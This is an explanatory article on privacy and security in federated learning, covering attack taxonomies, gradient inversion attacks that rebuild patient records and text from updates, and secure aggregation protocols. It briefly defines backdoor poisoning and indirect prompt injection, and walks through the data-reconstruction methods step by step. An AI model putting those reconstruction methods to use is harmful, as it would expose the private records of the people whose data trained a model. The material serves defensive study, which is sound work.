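# Building secure AI systems with encryption, federated learning and secure model design

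## What has to be protected, from whom, and with which tools

Machine learning produces programs whose behaviour comes from data rather than rules written by a programmer. These programs give attackers more targets than ordinary software does. The training data may contain medical records or private messages, the finished model may have taken years of costly work, and anyone who can influence the data or the inputs can influence what the program does. Tools for protecting these systems come from several fields. Cryptographers have developed ways to compute on encrypted data, chip makers sell processors that shield a program from the machine's owner, and statisticians have worked out how to publish results from a data set without exposing the people in it. Federated learning, in which several parties train one model while each keeps control of its own data, often combines these methods.

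Security in this sense concerns people who steal, spy or tamper. It is separate from whether a model behaves well, and neither guarantees the other. For example, a perfectly protected model can still give bad medical advice.

### From training to answers

A neural network is a long calculation that uses adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in a patient's record as a list of numbers, combines it with the weights in many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a prediction. This use of a finished model is called inference. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

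Training sets the weights. The training program makes a prediction for a record with a known answer, measures the error, and calculates how fast the error would change as each weight increases. These rates of change make up the gradient. The program then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. For example, a weight of 0.30 with a gradient of 2 and a step size of 0.01 becomes 0.28. The predictions improve after many such steps over many records.

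Several organisations can share the work of training a model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method that trains in rounds. In each round, a server sends the current weights to the participants. Each participant trains on its own data and returns an update, which is the resulting change to the weights. The server then averages the updates and applies the result to produce the weights for the next round.

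As an example, twenty hospitals, each with 5,000 patient records, want to train a shared model that estimates a patient's risk of a disease. A research institute coordinates the training from a server that it rents from a cloud company. The model has 10 million weights of 4 bytes each, so one update is 40 megabytes. Over 100 rounds of training, each hospital uploads 4 gigabytes and the server receives 80. Because the hospitals hold equal numbers of records, each counts for one twentieth of the average. Today's large language models have billions of weights, but 10 million is realistic for this kind of training. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives it as the size of the largest model that Google has so far trained with its newest federated system.

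### What an attacker can take or change

Research communities use different names for the same attacks, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy, AI 100-2, to standardize the vocabulary. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows.

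A thief can copy the records from a hospital's own computers, and a dishonest contributor can change them. NIST's term for inserting or modifying training samples is data poisoning. Availability poisoning makes the whole model worse, while targeted poisoning changes the prediction for a few chosen cases. In backdoor poisoning, the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. Poisoning has also happened outside the laboratory. In 2016, Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay less than 24 hours after its release, and the company took it down.

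During training, participants send updates to the server, and an update can reveal the data behind it. McMahan and colleagues themselves gave the example of a simple text model that represents a message by the words in it, where the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed. A participant can also craft an update to corrupt the shared model, which NIST calls model poisoning.

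After training, the weights are stored in a file, which in the hospital example is small enough to fit on any memory stick. A thief who copies it can run the model without the owner's permission and study it, which makes other attacks easier. Vassilev and colleagues leave ordinary break-ins to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies because a break-in exploits nothing statistical about the model. An auditor who worked only from their list would therefore miss the most direct way to steal the weights. A supplier may also deliver a model that already contains a backdoor, and researchers have found that such backdoors can survive further training by the buyer.

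Queries can contain private data, and they can also be used to attack the model. A doctor's query contains a patient's record, which the company running the model may have no right to read. An attacker's query may be an evasion attack, an input with small alterations that make the model misclassify it. Language models are also vulnerable because they receive instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence in a document can act as a command. NIST calls exploiting this weakness prompt injection, or indirect prompt injection when the attacker plants the text in a web page or file that the model will read later.

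An attacker may also use the model's answers to find out whether a particular record was in the training data (membership inference), recover the content of records (data reconstruction), or estimate facts about the whole data set, such as the share of patients with some sensitive attribute (property inference). Model extraction uses queries to obtain information about the model itself. NIST classifies all four attacks as "privacy compromise", although model extraction harms the model's owner and need not harm any patient.

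### Four goals that do not imply one another

Most protections against these attacks serve one of four goals: keeping the inputs (training records and queries) secret, keeping the weights secret, keeping the computation correct, and limiting what the outputs reveal. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, make similar distinctions using the example of a letter. The envelope provides input privacy by stopping the postal service from reading the contents. It doesn't provide output privacy, which would limit what the recipient can work out from the letter. A signature shows who wrote the letter, and an unbroken wax seal shows that nobody altered it. Their scheme has no separate category for weights, which could count as another party's secret input. Weights deserve their own category in AI systems because the owner of the model and the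 owners of the data are usually different people with different things to lose.

Suppose the hospitals train entirely under encryption, so that nobody outside a hospital sees a record or an update. The finished model still tends to make smaller errors on its training records than on others. Vassilev and colleagues describe a simple attack that uses this difference. The attacker takes the average error on training records as a threshold and guesses that any record with a smaller error was used in training. If every patient in the study had the same rare disease, a correct guess reveals a diagnosis. Promotional accounts of encrypted training tend to obscure this risk. Aaraj, Mateu and Sucasas, whose institute develops such tools, present encryption as an answer to inference attacks on federated learning in *Privacy and Security Foundations for training scalable decentralized AI*. Encryption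 protects against a server that inspects the updates, but not against someone who queries the released model, because that attack doesn't require seeing the updates.

Keeping a model's weights secret protects only the model's owner. A company that runs a diagnostic model on its own server and sells answers over the internet may guard the weights well, but it can still read every record a doctor submits.

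A computation can be correct without keeping anything secret. The hospitals could publish all 100,000 records together with the program, the starting weights and the random numbers it used, and anyone could then repeat the training and confirm the result. Correctness also does not guarantee a sound model. Training that runs without error on records that one hospital has falsified still produces a corrupted model, and an evasion attack can succeed against a network that computes exactly as its designers intended.

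Limiting the outputs also leaves the other three goals unmet. The institute could collect every record in readable form, train with carefully chosen noise, and release a model from which users learn very little about any patient, but its own staff would have read everything. The noise would not stop a competitor from copying the model either, because differential privacy (the formal version of this noise) protects the training data and gives no guarantee against model extraction, as Vassilev and colleagues note. The sources differ slightly on tampering. According to *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026), differential privacy does not in itself address malicious manipulation. Vassilev and colleagues say it can weaken poisoned updates to some extent but not stop them completely, and that it usually reduces accuracy.

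The goals can also conflict. If the server cannot see an individual update, it cannot easily detect that the update is malicious. Trask and colleagues treat this conflict between privacy and verification as a general problem. They also ask who has the authority to change the rules once the system is running, a question that no encryption scheme settles. Meeting all four goals would still not protect availability, because an attacker could flood the service with computationally demanding queries.

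### Who the adversary is

The research institute, as server operator, runs the coordinating program and can read whatever the hospitals send in readable form. The cloud host owns the machines, and an administrator there can look into their memory unless special hardware prevents it. Another hospital receives the current weights in every round and can send back whatever it likes. A user of the finished model can only send queries and study the answers, unless the model is on the user's device, in which case breaking into the device also exposes the weights. An outside thief has no role in the system and must first break into it. In indirect prompt injection, a stranger can attack without breaking in, by writing a page that the model later reads.

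What each party is willing to do matters as much as its position in the system. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol and tries to learn from what it sees. A malicious party departs from the protocol in any way that helps it, for instance by modifying, replaying or dropping messages (*Threats to Federated Learning*, 2020). Many protocols protect only against honest-but-curious parties, because defending against malicious ones takes more resources. Assuming that a research institute is honest but curious is less safe than its contract and audits may suggest, because a thief who breaks into its server gains all of its powers without being bound by either.

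An attacker's position also determines which attacks are possible. *Threats to Federated Learning* classifies poisoning as an attack by participants and the recovery of actual training inputs and labels as an attack by the server, while both can attempt membership and property inference. Designers therefore often make different assumptions about the server and the participants. *VFEFL* (2025), a scheme for encrypted federated learning, assumes an honest-but-curious server and malicious participants who may submit random or carefully crafted weights. Its security requires at least two honest participants.

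One honest participant is not enough, because all the others may collude. If a protocol reveals only the sum of the updates, a server operator who conspires with 19 of 20 hospitals can subtract their updates and recover the twentieth. No protocol that outputs an exact sum can prevent this. *Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (2022) sets this case aside as hardly realistic because participants are many and geographically scattered. That argument is convincing for a million phones but less convincing for 20 hospitals, several of which may belong to one owner.

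Calling a system "secure" means little without saying against whom. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, gives the example of a system with strong guarantees against a malicious analyst who studies the trained model but none against a malicious server. To make a usable security claim, a designer has to name the adversary, state whether it follows the protocol, and set a limit on how many participants may collude.

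### The tools

Federated learning lets several parties train one model under a coordinator while each keeps control of its own data. Usually, each party's records stay where they are and it sends only model updates, so there is no central store of records to steal.

Secure aggregation is a protocol that reveals the sum of the updates to a server without revealing any single update. The institute can still train the model because training requires only the average of the updates.

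Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it. A hospital could send an encrypted record to a cloud service and get back an encrypted prediction that only the hospital can decrypt. The most common scheme for neural networks is CKKS.

In multi-party computation, several parties compute a joint result from inputs they keep secret from one another. According to Trask and colleagues, it takes less computation than homomorphic encryption but more messages between the parties. *A Pragmatic Comparison of Cryptographic Computation Technologies for Machine Learning* (2026) states that the security of multi-party computation depends on the parties not colluding, while homomorphic encryption relies on a mathematical problem called learning with errors being hard to solve.

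A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that keeps the program and data inside it encrypted and isolated from the machine's operator. The hardware can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which software it has loaded, which a hospital can check before sending anything. The isolation is imperfect because running time and memory access patterns may still reveal information about the data.

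Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a system releases, and a training program meets it by adding noise. The size of the limit is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means more privacy. In the central form, the server adds the noise after combining the updates, so the hospitals have to trust the server. In the local form, each participant adds noise before sending its update, which also protects against the server. The noise reduces accuracy, and *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (2026) describes this loss as a major difficulty for larger models, since the budget has to cover more weights.

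A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a computation correctly and reveals nothing else about the inputs. The server could prove that it added the updates properly, and a hospital could prove that the numbers in its update lie within an agreed range. Checking such a proof can take milliseconds, but producing it takes much more computation.

The table sets each tool against the four goals. "No" means that the tool by itself does not serve the goal.

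| Tool | Inputs secret | Weights secret | Computation correct | Outputs limited | Adversary it addresses, and on what condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Partly: records stay local, updates leak | No: participants receive the weights | No | No | Outside thief or server operator who wants the raw records |
| Secure aggregation | Yes, for single updates | No | No | No: the sum is visible | Curious server operator, unless all but one participant collude with it |
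| Homomorphic encryption | Yes | Only if the owner encrypts them too | No | No | Cloud host or server operator without the key |
| Multi-party computation | Yes | Yes, if the owner enters them as a secret input | Only in versions built for malicious parties | No | The other computing parties, if too few of them collude |
| TEE | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the program that the attestation names | No | Cloud host and server operator, if the hardware holds |
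| Differential privacy | Only with local noise | No | No | Yes, for training records | Users and anyone else who receives the model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, from whoever checks the proof | Yes, from whoever checks the proof | Yes | No | Malicious server operator or participant |

Differential privacy is the only entry that serves the last goal, and it does little for the other goals. Hospitals that distrust both the institute and the model's future users therefore need at least two tools, or they have to add so much noise themselves that the predictions become less accurate.

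### Origins

Two of the main lines of work began within months of each other. In *CryptoNets*, Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues (2016) showed that a cloud service could run a neural network on encrypted images of handwritten digits without learning either the image or the answer. Their system reached 99% accuracy and made about 59,000 predictions an hour on a single PC. In the same year, McMahan and colleagues at Google circulated the averaging method described above, which they called federated averaging and published at a conference in 2017. They acknowledged that participants still had to trust the server to some degree, and raised the possibility of adding multi-party computation and differential privacy. By 2019 the standard advice was to combine techniques. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* recommends layers that fail independently, such as a multi-party protocol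 inside a TEE, so that privacy survives if either one breaks. *PrivacyBench* (2026) finds that single techniques are widely used but their combinations are still underexplored. Google trains models for its Android keyboard with a system, described by Daly and colleagues, that combines TEEs with differential privacy and a public log of the programs that may touch the data. Phones now upload their training data encrypted and the TEEs do the training, so Google now defines federated learning by participants' control over their data rather than by where the computation takes place. The 2019 survey had ranked this arrangement, with raw examples in a server-side TEE, well below sending updates, because a failure of the hardware would expose the examples themselves.

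## Training without collecting the data, and what the updates still reveal

### Federated averaging

In McMahan and colleagues' federated averaging, the server starts each round by sending the current weights to some or all of the participants. Each participant splits its records into small batches. For each batch in turn, it computes the gradient and moves its own copy of the weights a small step. It may go through its records several times before it returns its new weights or, equivalently, its update.

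The server then takes a weighted mean, so a participant with more records counts for more:

w = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (n_K/n)·w_K

Here w₁ is participant 1's weights after local training, n₁ is its number of records, and n is the total number of records across all K participants. The twenty hospitals count equally because each has 5,000 records. If one had 50,000 instead, it would count for about a third of the average.

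Training locally reduces traffic. With batches of 50, a hospital takes 100 steps in one pass through its records before it uploads its 40-megabyte update. If it sent the server a gradient after every step, it would upload 400 gigabytes over all 10,000 training steps instead of 4. Local steps are not quite as useful as shared ones, because each hospital's copy of the model shifts towards its own patients. Even so, McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with a method that sends one gradient per round.

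Averaging the weights of two neural networks can produce a very bad network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. The average performed badly when the two networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it made smaller errors on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging relies on this effect, so the server starts each round by sending every participant the same weights.

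### Phones and institutions

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* named the two main kinds of deployment. Cross-device learning runs on phones and similar devices, as in Apple's keyboard and "Hey Siri" voice recognition. Cross-silo learning involves organisations such as hospitals or banks. According to *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022), a cross-device system can have millions of participants, while a cross-silo system usually has fewer than a hundred.

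Phones often drop out of training, so the server coordinating them has to continue without those that don't respond. They typically take part only while charging and on unmetered wi-fi, and each joins only a few rounds a day. McMahan and colleagues assumed an upload speed of 1 megabyte per second or less, at which the hospitals' 40-megabyte update would take at least 40 seconds. Twenty hospitals with permanent connections can all join every round, and the institute can wait for a late one rather than lose the contribution of its 5,000 records. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) adds that organisations can connect to one another directly, without a server, more easily than phones can.

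In both settings, data differs between participants. Some phone users type far more than others, and nobody's messages are typical of the whole population. Dropouts can make this worse because speakers of American and British English plug in their phones at different hours, so the mix of dialects changes with the time of day. Hospitals' data differs too, for instance when one hospital treats mostly children.

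The setting also affects what a curious server can learn. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that the server does not need to know who sent an update, so phones could send theirs through an anonymising network. Twenty hospitals are much easier to tell apart, and the institute receives 100 updates from each. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists leakage that builds up over several rounds as one of the newer threats.

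### Why an update is not anonymous

An update is a long list of numbers with no names in it, but it can contain a patient's record almost directly. Consider a fully connected layer, the simplest building block of a neural network. It computes y = Wx + b, where x is the input, W is a table of weights and b is a list of further weights called biases. Each output has its own row of W and its own bias:

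yᵢ = Wᵢ₁x₁ + Wᵢ₂x₂ + … + bᵢ

Raising the bias bᵢ by a tiny amount raises yᵢ by the same amount. Raising the weight Wᵢ₁ by that amount raises yᵢ by x₁ times as much. The gradient for Wᵢ₁ is therefore x₁ times the gradient for bᵢ, and the same holds for every other weight in the row with its own input. Row i of the weight gradient is thus the input x multiplied by the gradient for bᵢ, which is also included in the update.

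Suppose a hospital trains on one record and the server receives a bias gradient of 0.5 and the matching row of the weight gradient, (1.0, −0.5, 2.0). Dividing the row by 0.5 gives the patient's record, x = (2, −1, 4). This also works without the step size, because the update after one step is the gradient multiplied by a single constant, which cancels in the division.

*Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) proved that an attacker can recover the input from the gradients of any network with only fully connected layers, as long as each layer has at least one output with a non-zero gradient. The attacker recovers the last layer's input, uses it to work out the gradients for the layer before, and repeats this back to the first layer.

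With a larger batch, the division can return a mix of records instead of one patient's record. Suppose the batch also contains a second patient with the record (0, 3, 0) and the same bias gradient of 0.5. The server receives the summed gradients, which are 1.0 for the bias and (1.0, 1.0, 2.0) for the row. Dividing the row by the bias gradient gives (1, 1, 2), the average of the two records. But many networks switch off an output when its value is negative, and a switched-off output adds nothing to the gradient. If only one patient in the batch activates a particular output, dividing that output's row by its bias gradient still gives the patient's exact record.

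### Reconstructing images

Image networks rarely start with a fully connected layer, so attackers usually have to search for the input. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) introduced the method that most later work builds on. The attacker starts with a random image and a random label, and computes the gradient they would produce in the shared model. The attacker then adjusts the image and label to reduce the squared difference between this gradient and the one the participant sent. The process resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the data changes.

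Zhu and colleagues obtained nearly exact copies of small images, including photographs of faces, after up to 1,200 repetitions. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the copies had a mean squared error below 0.03, compared with more than 0.2 for an earlier method. They also recovered sentences from BERT, a language model, with a few wrong words. However, they made the task easier by using networks with random, untrained weights and, because the search needs second derivatives, by using smoother functions than usual in the image networks.

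Geiping and colleagues removed several of these simplifications. They compared only the directions of the two gradients, not their sizes, because gradients become small as a model improves. They also favoured images in which neighbouring pixels are similar. Their attack recovered recognisable photographs from a trained network of 152 layers, but the results depended heavily on the picture. It recovered much of two photographs of fish and almost nothing of one of a black swan. When they tried a batch of 100 small images, most of the reconstructions were unrecognisable, but a viewer could still make out the object in the five best ones. Averaging therefore protects people unevenly, and a participant can't know in advance whose record will remain recognisable.

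Geiping and colleagues assumed the attacker knew the labels. This is often realistic, because an attacker can usually work them out from the last layer's gradient. They also assumed the server followed the protocol. A malicious server has a much easier task, since it can put a fully connected layer at the front of the model and use the division described above.

### Reconstructing text

*DAGER* (2024) recovers text by testing every token in a language model's vocabulary. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and the model represents each one by a list of numbers called an embedding. Text looks harder to recover because a search cannot move gradually from one word to another, but the vocabulary is finite, with about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2, so the attacker can test them all in turn.

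The test uses the same fact as the division. The gradient in the model's first attention layer is built from multiples of the input embeddings. If the batch contains fewer tokens than an embedding has numbers, these multiples fill only a small part of the space of possible embeddings. The embedding of any token in the text lies inside this part, and any other embedding almost certainly lies outside it. The attacker keeps the tokens that pass. To assemble them into sentences, the attacker starts from each possible first token, adds one token at a time and checks whether the longer sequence still fits the second layer's gradient.

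With GPT-2, *DAGER* recovered 98% of the words from batches of 32 film reviews but only 3% from batches of 64, which contained too many tokens for the model's 768-number embeddings. The best earlier attack recovered less than 10% of the words from GPT-2, even with batches of eight. A larger model can leak more because its embeddings are longer. With Llama-2 7B, whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers, *DAGER* recovered more than 98% of the words from batches of 128 short texts. It works less well on models such as BERT, in which every position depends on the whole text, because the attacker cannot build the sentence from left to right. With BERT, it recovered 37% of the words from batches of eight film reviews.

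The limit applies to total tokens, so a few long documents can reach it. Eight medical notes of 500 tokens each would just fit within Llama-2's limit. An update computed from 5,000 such notes would involve 2.5 million tokens, far too many for this method to recover exactly.

### How realistic the threat is

Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue in *SoK* that these experiments exaggerate the danger. After testing image reconstruction under more ordinary conditions, they call the attacks "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". Much of their case rests on the number of training steps a participant takes locally before sending an update. They scored reconstructions on a scale where 0 means a perfect copy and treated anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. With four small images, one attack scored 0.02 after one local step, 0.12 after two and 0.25 after eight. A real participant usually takes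 far more than eight. In a separate test with small batches, knowing the participant's training settings hardly helped the attacker.

Other experiments show that taking several local steps does not always prevent recovery. Geiping and colleagues recovered a single image equally well after 100 steps, and *DAGER* recovered 95% of the words after ten passes over 16 texts. Step size probably explains part of the disagreement. Geiping and colleagues used very small steps, which leave the weights close to where they started, so the update remains close to a simple multiple of the first gradient. When *DAGER* used steps five times as large, recovery fell to 84%. Designers should therefore not assume that a given number of local steps guarantees protection.

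Du and colleagues also found that most of the leakage came early in training. For one of their networks, reconstruction failed after about 15 of 100 rounds. Reconstructions also lost detail. A reconstructed photograph of a clock showed its outline but not the correct time. They proved that when a batch contains more numbers than the model has weights, at least one other batch produces the same gradient, so an attacker cannot be sure which is real. This result gives the hospitals no protection, because their batches are too small. If each record holds 100 numbers, a hospital's 5,000 records contain 500,000 numbers, far fewer than the model's 10 million weights.

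In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested newer image models under conditions that favour the attacker, with one image per batch, one local step and known labels. The attacks recovered recognisable structure from only one of five modern image classifiers, and adding a second image to the batch reduced that reconstruction to noise. Most of the authors work for Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software, but they state their study's limits clearly. They tested one target image per setting and judged success partly by eye. They also excluded attackers who have a model trained on similar pictures, although such attackers can do considerably better.

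In these tests, small design choices could determine whether a network leaked data. Two versions of an 18-layer network differed only in the order of operations inside each block, yet one leaked and the other did not. An object detector resisted the attack under normal training but leaked when the participant used fixed values to rescale the signals inside the network. Valadi and colleagues therefore recommend assessing each system separately. They warn that medical imaging often uses small networks and low-resolution images, which resemble the vulnerable cases.

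Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish project in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The project did not continue after the Swedish data protection authority concluded that the weights each provider shared might expose sensitive information through such attacks. The project used tables of patient data, as the hospitals in the running example do, so the newer results on images do not show whether the authority was too cautious.

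For those hospitals, the danger depends mainly on how many records go into each update. Training on 5,000 records for 100 local steps mixes the data heavily. But if a hospital trained only on patients admitted since the last round, and only one had been admitted, the server could recover that patient's record by division. Requiring a minimum number of records per update would prevent this, but an attacker who can't reconstruct a record may still learn whether the batch included a patient with a certain condition.

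The argument about malicious servers is similar. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes that participants run statistical checks on the weights they receive before training, and concludes that these checks keep attacks by malicious servers from being a serious threat in practice. Geiping and colleagues had described a subtler manipulation, swapping two rows in the model's last layer, which they thought a participant would struggle to notice. The checks only help participants who run them, and a phone user depends on the app to do so.

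Simple changes to the updates can also help. Du and colleagues stopped the attacks they tested by rounding each number in the update to 2 bits, which reduced accuracy by no more than 5% on one image task. Zhu and colleagues had found that rounding to 16 bits did not stop their attack, and that rounding to 8 bits did but cut accuracy from 76% to 54%. Changes that stop known attacks may not stop new ones. Secure aggregation and differential privacy offer stronger protection.

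### Fine-tuning language models

Organisations that want a custom language model usually fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on their own texts. Sending every weight of a 7-billion-weight model would take 14 gigabytes per hospital per round, at 2 bytes per weight. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual alternative, in which participants freeze the original weights and train small additional parts called adapters.

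The best-known kind of adapter is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It keeps a table of weights W frozen and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, so the layer computes Wx + BAx for an input x. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. A has r rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and r columns, where r is the rank. At rank 8, A and B together hold about 65,500 numbers, and participants send only these.

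The following sizes are for a model with the dimensions of Llama-2 7B, which has 32 layers. Each layer has adapters on two weight matrices, and each number takes up 2 bytes.

| What each hospital sends | Numbers trained | Upload per round | Upload over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 4.2 million | 8.4 MB | 0.84 GB |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 134 million | 268 MB | 27 GB |
| All weights | 7 billion | 14 GB | 1,400 GB |

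At rank 8, fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight model takes less traffic than training the hospitals' original model of 10 million weights.

Partial updates contain less information than full ones. Du and colleagues argue that this severely restricts what an attacker can learn, and *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) agrees that it makes reconstructing images more ambiguous. Its attack compensates by using a pretrained image generator to limit the search to realistic pictures. The attacker may then recover a plausible image rather than the real one.

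For text, small updates offer less protection. The input x passes through A, so each row of A's gradient is again a multiple of x when the batch contains one token, and a mixture of inputs when it contains more. *DAGER* recovered 94 to 95% of the words from adapters of rank 256. *MineGrad* (2026) simulated 100 users who fine-tuned versions of BERT and the related model RoBERTa to classify texts, and who sent only their adapter gradients. Its reconstructions were perfect or nearly perfect on every data set. Recovery was better at higher ranks, which give the attacker more rows, and worse for longer texts.

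Large batches may also protect data less than they used to. *SOMP* (2026) separates texts mixed together in one gradient, and improves most on earlier attacks when the texts are long and the batches large. However, users in *MineGrad* sent gradients, while hospitals using federated averaging would send the result of many local steps over thousands of notes. Hospitals that fine-tune on a few short notes at a time are much closer to the conditions in which these attacks succeed, and a smaller adapter alone would not make their updates safe to expose to the server.

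## Hiding each participant's update from the server

The attacks on a participant's update fail if the server never receives it in readable form. Federated averaging needs only the sum of the updates, so participants can mask what they send, provided the masks cancel when the server adds the messages. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) turned this idea into a protocol for phones in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, and much later work on secure aggregation builds on their protocol.

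### Masks that cancel

Each pair of participants agrees on a random number, called a mask. One adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it. Suppose parties 1, 2 and 3 hold the values 3, 5 and 7, and their masks are m₁₂ = 20, m₁₃ = 45 and m₂₃ = 60. In each pair, the lower-numbered party adds the mask. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the remainder after division by 100 is kept.

- Party 1 sends 3 + 20 + 45 = 68.
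- Party 2 sends 5 − 20 + 60 = 45.
- Party 3 sends 7 − 45 − 60 = −98, which is 2 modulo 100.

The server adds 68, 45 and 2 to get 115, or 15 modulo 100, which is the sum of 3, 5 and 7. It learns nothing more from the separate messages. Each mask is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so a message of 68 is equally likely whatever party 1's value is.

Each hospital masks its update the same way, with a separate mask for each of the 10 million numbers. The hospitals first scale and round these numbers to integers and choose a modulus large enough to hold the sum across all 20 hospitals. If they round to 16 bits, each masked number takes 21 bits and the upload is about 26 megabytes, less than the original 40 because of the rounding. Rounding to 32 bits would make it about 46 megabytes.

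Each pair of hospitals agrees on a short seed, and both expand it into a 40-megabyte mask with a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output looks random to anyone without the seed. Twenty hospitals form 190 pairs, so there are 190 seeds, of which each hospital knows 19. Exchanging the masks themselves would require sending far more data, because each hospital would need a fresh mask with each of the 19 others, or 760 megabytes per round.

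The hospitals agree on these seeds through Diffie-Hellman key agreement. Hospital A picks a secret number a and publishes gᵃ, where g is public. Hospital B does the same with b. They use a kind of arithmetic in which nobody knows a practical way to recover a from gᵃ. A then computes (gᵇ)ᵃ and B computes (gᵃ)ᵇ. Both get gᵃᵇ and derive the seed from it. The server passes on the public values but cannot compute gᵃᵇ from them.

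### Dropouts and late messages

If party 3 goes offline before sending its message, the server has only 68 + 45 = 113, or 13 modulo 100, although the remaining values add up to 8. The extra 5 comes from the masks that party 3 would have cancelled (45 + 60 = 105, or 5 modulo 100). The server could ask parties 1 and 2 for these masks, but they might also drop out before answering, which would leave more masks to recover.

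In the protocol, each participant therefore uses Shamir's secret sharing to split its Diffie-Hellman secret into shares in case it drops out. For a threshold t, it draws a random polynomial of degree t − 1 whose value at zero is the secret, and gives every participant one point on the polynomial. Any t points determine the polynomial, but t − 1 points are equally consistent with every possible secret. Participants encrypt the shares and send them to each other through the server. When a participant drops out, the server collects t shares from the others, rebuilds the secret and recomputes the missing masks.

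This recovery can expose a party's private value. Suppose party 3 was only slow, and its message of 2 arrives after the server has recovered that party's masks. The server can compute 2 + 45 + 60 = 107, which gives party 3's private value of 7. A dishonest server could do this deliberately by pretending that party 3 had dropped out.

Each participant therefore adds a second, private mask and splits the seed for this mask among the others too. If party 3's private mask is 30, it sends 32, and removing the pairwise masks gives 37, which still includes the private mask. For each participant, the server may request shares of the Diffie-Hellman secret if the participant dropped out, or shares of the private seed if its message arrived. Honest participants never release both kinds of share for the same participant.

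A malicious server could still tell some participants that party 3 dropped out and others that it survived, and so collect both kinds of share. To prevent this, participants sign the list of survivors they received from the server, and release shares only after seeing at least t signatures on the same list. Suppose there are 20 hospitals, t is 14, and six hospitals conspire with the server. Two contradictory lists would need 28 signatures. The six can sign both lists, but the 14 honest hospitals sign only once each, so the server can obtain at most 26. Six hospitals can drop out without stopping the round, and every sum includes at least eight honest hospitals. If no hospital conspires with the server, a threshold of 11 is enough.

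Dropouts mostly add to the server's computing time, because it has to recompute the masks between each missing participant and every survivor. Bonawitz and colleagues simulated 1,000 participants with 100,000 numbers each. Each participant needed 1.7 seconds of computation, while the server needed 5 seconds when everyone stayed and almost 7 minutes when 30% dropped out. In the hospitals' worst case, with six dropouts and 14 survivors, the server would have to recompute 84 masks.

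### One message per participant

The protocol takes four exchanges with the server, or five with the signed lists, and a phone has to stay online for all of them. Gascón and Raykova (2026) write in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that this requirement limited the use of secure aggregation at Google, which had deployed two generations of such protocols. An intermediate design, presented in *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*, instead reduced each participant's work. That work grows in proportion to the number of participants in the 2017 protocol, but much more slowly in this design.

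Newer protocols need only one message from each participant. They use encryption in which adding the encrypted values adds both the values and their keys. In a simplified version, the three parties add secret keys of 40, 10 and 25 to their values and send 43, 15 and 32. The server adds these to get 90. A small committee holds shares of the keys and helps the server recover only their sum, 75, which the server subtracts to get 15, the sum of the values. A party can disconnect after sending its message. *OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) proposed a protocol of this type, and Willow followed in 2025. Willow lets the set of participants change from one sum to the next, and relies on a committee to check that the server added the messages correctly. Checking requires no secret information, so many kinds of organisation could serve on this committee.

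In Willow, the committee's work grows with the number of participants. Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2026), in *WillowFold*, replaced most of that work with checking a proof the server builds as messages arrive. For 8 million participants, the proof is under 60 kilobytes and a committee member can check it in under a second. Hafezi and colleagues also found that Willow's security proof had not ruled out an attacker who submits an encrypted message derived from someone else's, so published security proofs deserve the same scrutiny as the software.

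A malicious server could also lie about committee members. In the scheme of *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), the server could report honest members as missing to obtain their secrets from the rest. The remaining members therefore refuse to help if the server's list of missing members is longer than half the secret-sharing threshold.

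Google now combines a one-message protocol with TEEs to collect statistics from Android's SafetyCore, a service that supports safety features on phones. The 20 hospitals would gain little from this design because they have permanent connections and can complete five exchanges.

### Encrypting the updates instead

Masks hide the individual updates, but the server still sees their sum and therefore the model. With homomorphic encryption, the hospitals encrypt their updates, the server adds them without the decryption key, and the hospitals decrypt the result. IBM Research's *Federated Learning meets Homomorphic Encryption* points out that the server then cannot steal the model either. The system also needs no recovery procedure when a hospital drops out, because the server can add whatever updates arrive.

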